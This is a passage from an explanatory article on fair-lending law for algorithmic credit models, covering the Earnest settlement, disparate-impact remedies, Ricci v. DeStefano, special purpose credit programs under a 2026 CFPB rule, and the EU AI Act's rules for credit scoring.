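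The settlement also covers the reasons that Earnest gave to refused applicants. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of it left out educational inputs that the models used. If the real reason was missing, staff picked another. Later, a model generated the reasons, but when it failed, an employee had to explain the refusal without knowing its cause. Earnest must now use interpretable models and be able to check every reason it sends. The duty to give accurate reasons applies to every kind of credit, and the CFPB's 2026 rule doesn't remove it.

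### Using race to measure a gap

Calculating an AIR or running matched pairs doesn't itself treat any applicant differently, because it changes nobody's loan. Congress added incentives for self-testing to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1996. Under certain conditions, a lender that corrects the problems it finds can keep the results from regulators and people who sue it. This protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending matched testers to a branch and, arguably, running edited applications through a model. It doesn't cover an analysis of existing loan files, so a plaintiff may be able to obtain a lender's figures on gaps between groups.

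The legal protection for testing doesn't specify how a lender should determine an applicant's race. Some industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating race to check their compliance, because lenders would still be subject to other disparate-impact laws. The usual method is to infer race from surnames and addresses. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* calls this "dodgy" and cites its high error rates for minorities. Xin and colleagues showed that the errors are real, but they can hide a racial gap as well as exaggerate one. They are a reason to report the uncertainty, but they don't show that a lender with a large measured gap has no gap.

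### Changing the inputs or the single cut-off

Adding better information about repayment is the remedy with the least legal risk. A lender that adds every applicant's rent payments to its model because they improve its predictions doesn't need to use race. Deleting a weak predictor is nearly as safe. Massachusetts required Earnest to drop the college default rate and school rank, and a lender could defend the same change by showing that its predictions remain almost as accurate.

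The lender's reasons for the change now matter more. Under the revised federal rule, neutral criteria are still unlawful if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected attribute. The word "advantaging" covers proxies that a lender uses to help a group. Rent payments shouldn't count as a proxy if they predict repayment within each group. Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving colleges is a harder case because it depended on the racial make-up of the applicant's college, although it didn't use her own race.

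A lender can also lower its cut-off for everyone. If the four-band lender approved the 60% band in both groups, its AIR would rise from 0.50 to 0.56 and its profit would fall from $22,000 to $12,000. If it approved the 60% band only in group B, its AIR would rise to 0.63 and its profit would fall to $18,000. The race-blind option costs more and raises the AIR less because the lender also approves 60 people in group A. They would get loans they would otherwise be refused, but 24 of them would default.

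### Using race to choose or train a race-blind model

Reweighting, fairness penalties, adversarial training and the search for a less discriminatory alternative all use group data during development, but the finished model doesn't use it. Supporters argue that these methods therefore avoid disparate treatment, because the lender applies the same model to everyone and changing an applicant's recorded race would not change her result.

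Opponents focus on why the lender chose that model. In the 60% band, the first of the two equally accurate models from the last section approves 30 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the second reverses those numbers. If the lender picks the second to raise its AIR, it denies at least 20 people in group A whom the first model would have approved. They could argue that they were denied because of their race, even though the model didn't use race as an input.

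The FTC takes this side in general terms. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's view that making decisions because of their racial outcomes is itself discriminatory, and argues that disparate-impact liability forces businesses into "racial balancing". It also cites a June 9, 2026 opinion in which the Justice Department concluded that the federal government can't constitutionally coerce employers into race-motivated decisions. Both arguments mainly concern what the government may require. A private lender that searches voluntarily isn't bound by the Constitution's equal protection clause, but it must still comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

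Opponents of the CFPB's rule replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders using protected attributes to avoid liability. Some also argued that credit differs from jobs or university places because applicants don't compete for a fixed number of loans. Applicants often don't, which suggests a safer way to choose a model. If the alternative approves 30 people from each group instead of swapping 20 loans between them, nobody in group A has to lose a loan, though the lender takes on more risk.

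Scalia was writing in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case that both sides can cite. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates did much better than minority candidates. The Supreme Court held this unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact suit. But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider race beforehand, when designing a test to give everyone a fair opportunity.

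Choosing between models before launch resembles designing the exam in *Ricci*. Replacing a model because of its results looks more like throwing out the exam results, but the lender isn't cancelling loans it has already granted. On balance, the case for allowing a search before launch seems stronger. Still, if courts applied *Ricci* to credit, the CFPB's rule would prevent a lender from justifying its choice by the risk of losing a disparate-impact suit under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because it couldn't lose one. It would have to point to the Fair Housing Act or state law instead.

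The methods also leave different records. A lender that searches for alternatives can show that it compared complete models on accuracy and approvals. Relabelling leaves a record of the lender changing particular people's outcomes because of their race, which would be much harder to explain to a judge. A fairness penalty falls between the two, since the lender writes the racial gap into the model's objective. The purpose of averaging over groups is easier to defend, because the method aims to remove the effect of race, not to reach a chosen ratio. But the model has race as an input, and the lender would need to show that an applicant's own race never enters the calculation.

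### Group-specific cut-offs and special purpose credit programs

A lender with separate cut-offs uses an applicant's group to decide her application. If the four-band lender favours group B near the cut-off, each of the 120 people it refuses in group A's 80% band could point to a riskier applicant who got a loan because of their group. The Act protects "any applicant", so the lender's wish to help a disadvantaged group is no defence. Score alignment, ranking a field within groups, and adding race to improve calibration, as in Coots and colleagues' experiment, all have the same problem.

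Age is a partial exception, because the Act allows lenders to consider age in order to favour applicants who are 62 or over. A lower cut-off for these applicants may therefore be lawful where a lower cut-off for women is not.

Special purpose credit programs used to offer a wider exception. A for-profit lender could write a plan for a class of people who would probably be denied credit under its usual standards or get it on worse terms, and could limit the program to people who shared a protected attribute. Since July 2026, as Cooley explains, such a lender can't use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. It can still use attributes such as religion or marital status, but only with evidence that each participant would be refused credit because of that attribute. This requirement is odd because, if the lender itself would be the one refusing credit, providing the evidence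 would come close to admitting discrimination.

A lender also can no longer justify a program on the grounds that a group gets worse terms, such as higher interest rates. That would rule out much of the lower-rate program that Upstart proposed during its monitorship. The CFPB has withdrawn its 2020 guidance on how to set up these programs, calling it outdated (Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*).

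NFHA argues that the rule effectively abolishes a right that Congress gave for-profit lenders. The CFPB has some support in the Act, which covers only programs that meet the agency's standards. Congressional negotiators wrote in 1976 that the exception was for people who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit", which fits the removal of the clause about worse terms. That statement offers less support for excluding race and sex altogether, since a lender might be able to prove that a racial group was effectively denied credit.

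Non-profit organisations have more freedom because the Act separately exempts credit assistance programs they run for their members or for an economically disadvantaged class, and the new limits apply only to for-profit lenders. A bank might support such a program, but if it also took part as a lender, it would have to check whether the limits applied to its role.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The developer must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties apply to a lender that builds its own model. A lender that buys one must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. The Act may not cover a scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand, as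 Earnest's staff did.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so lenders should check the current text for the start date.

European data protection law generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data under these rules, so a European lender can test for gaps between men and women more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

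Permission to use ethnicity in a test doesn't let a lender use it in loan decisions. EU law bans direct racial discrimination in services offered to the public, so separate cut-offs by ethnicity would be risky there too. It also bans indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and isn't an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. So a European lender still has to answer much the same questions about its model that the CFPB has dropped from American credit regulation.
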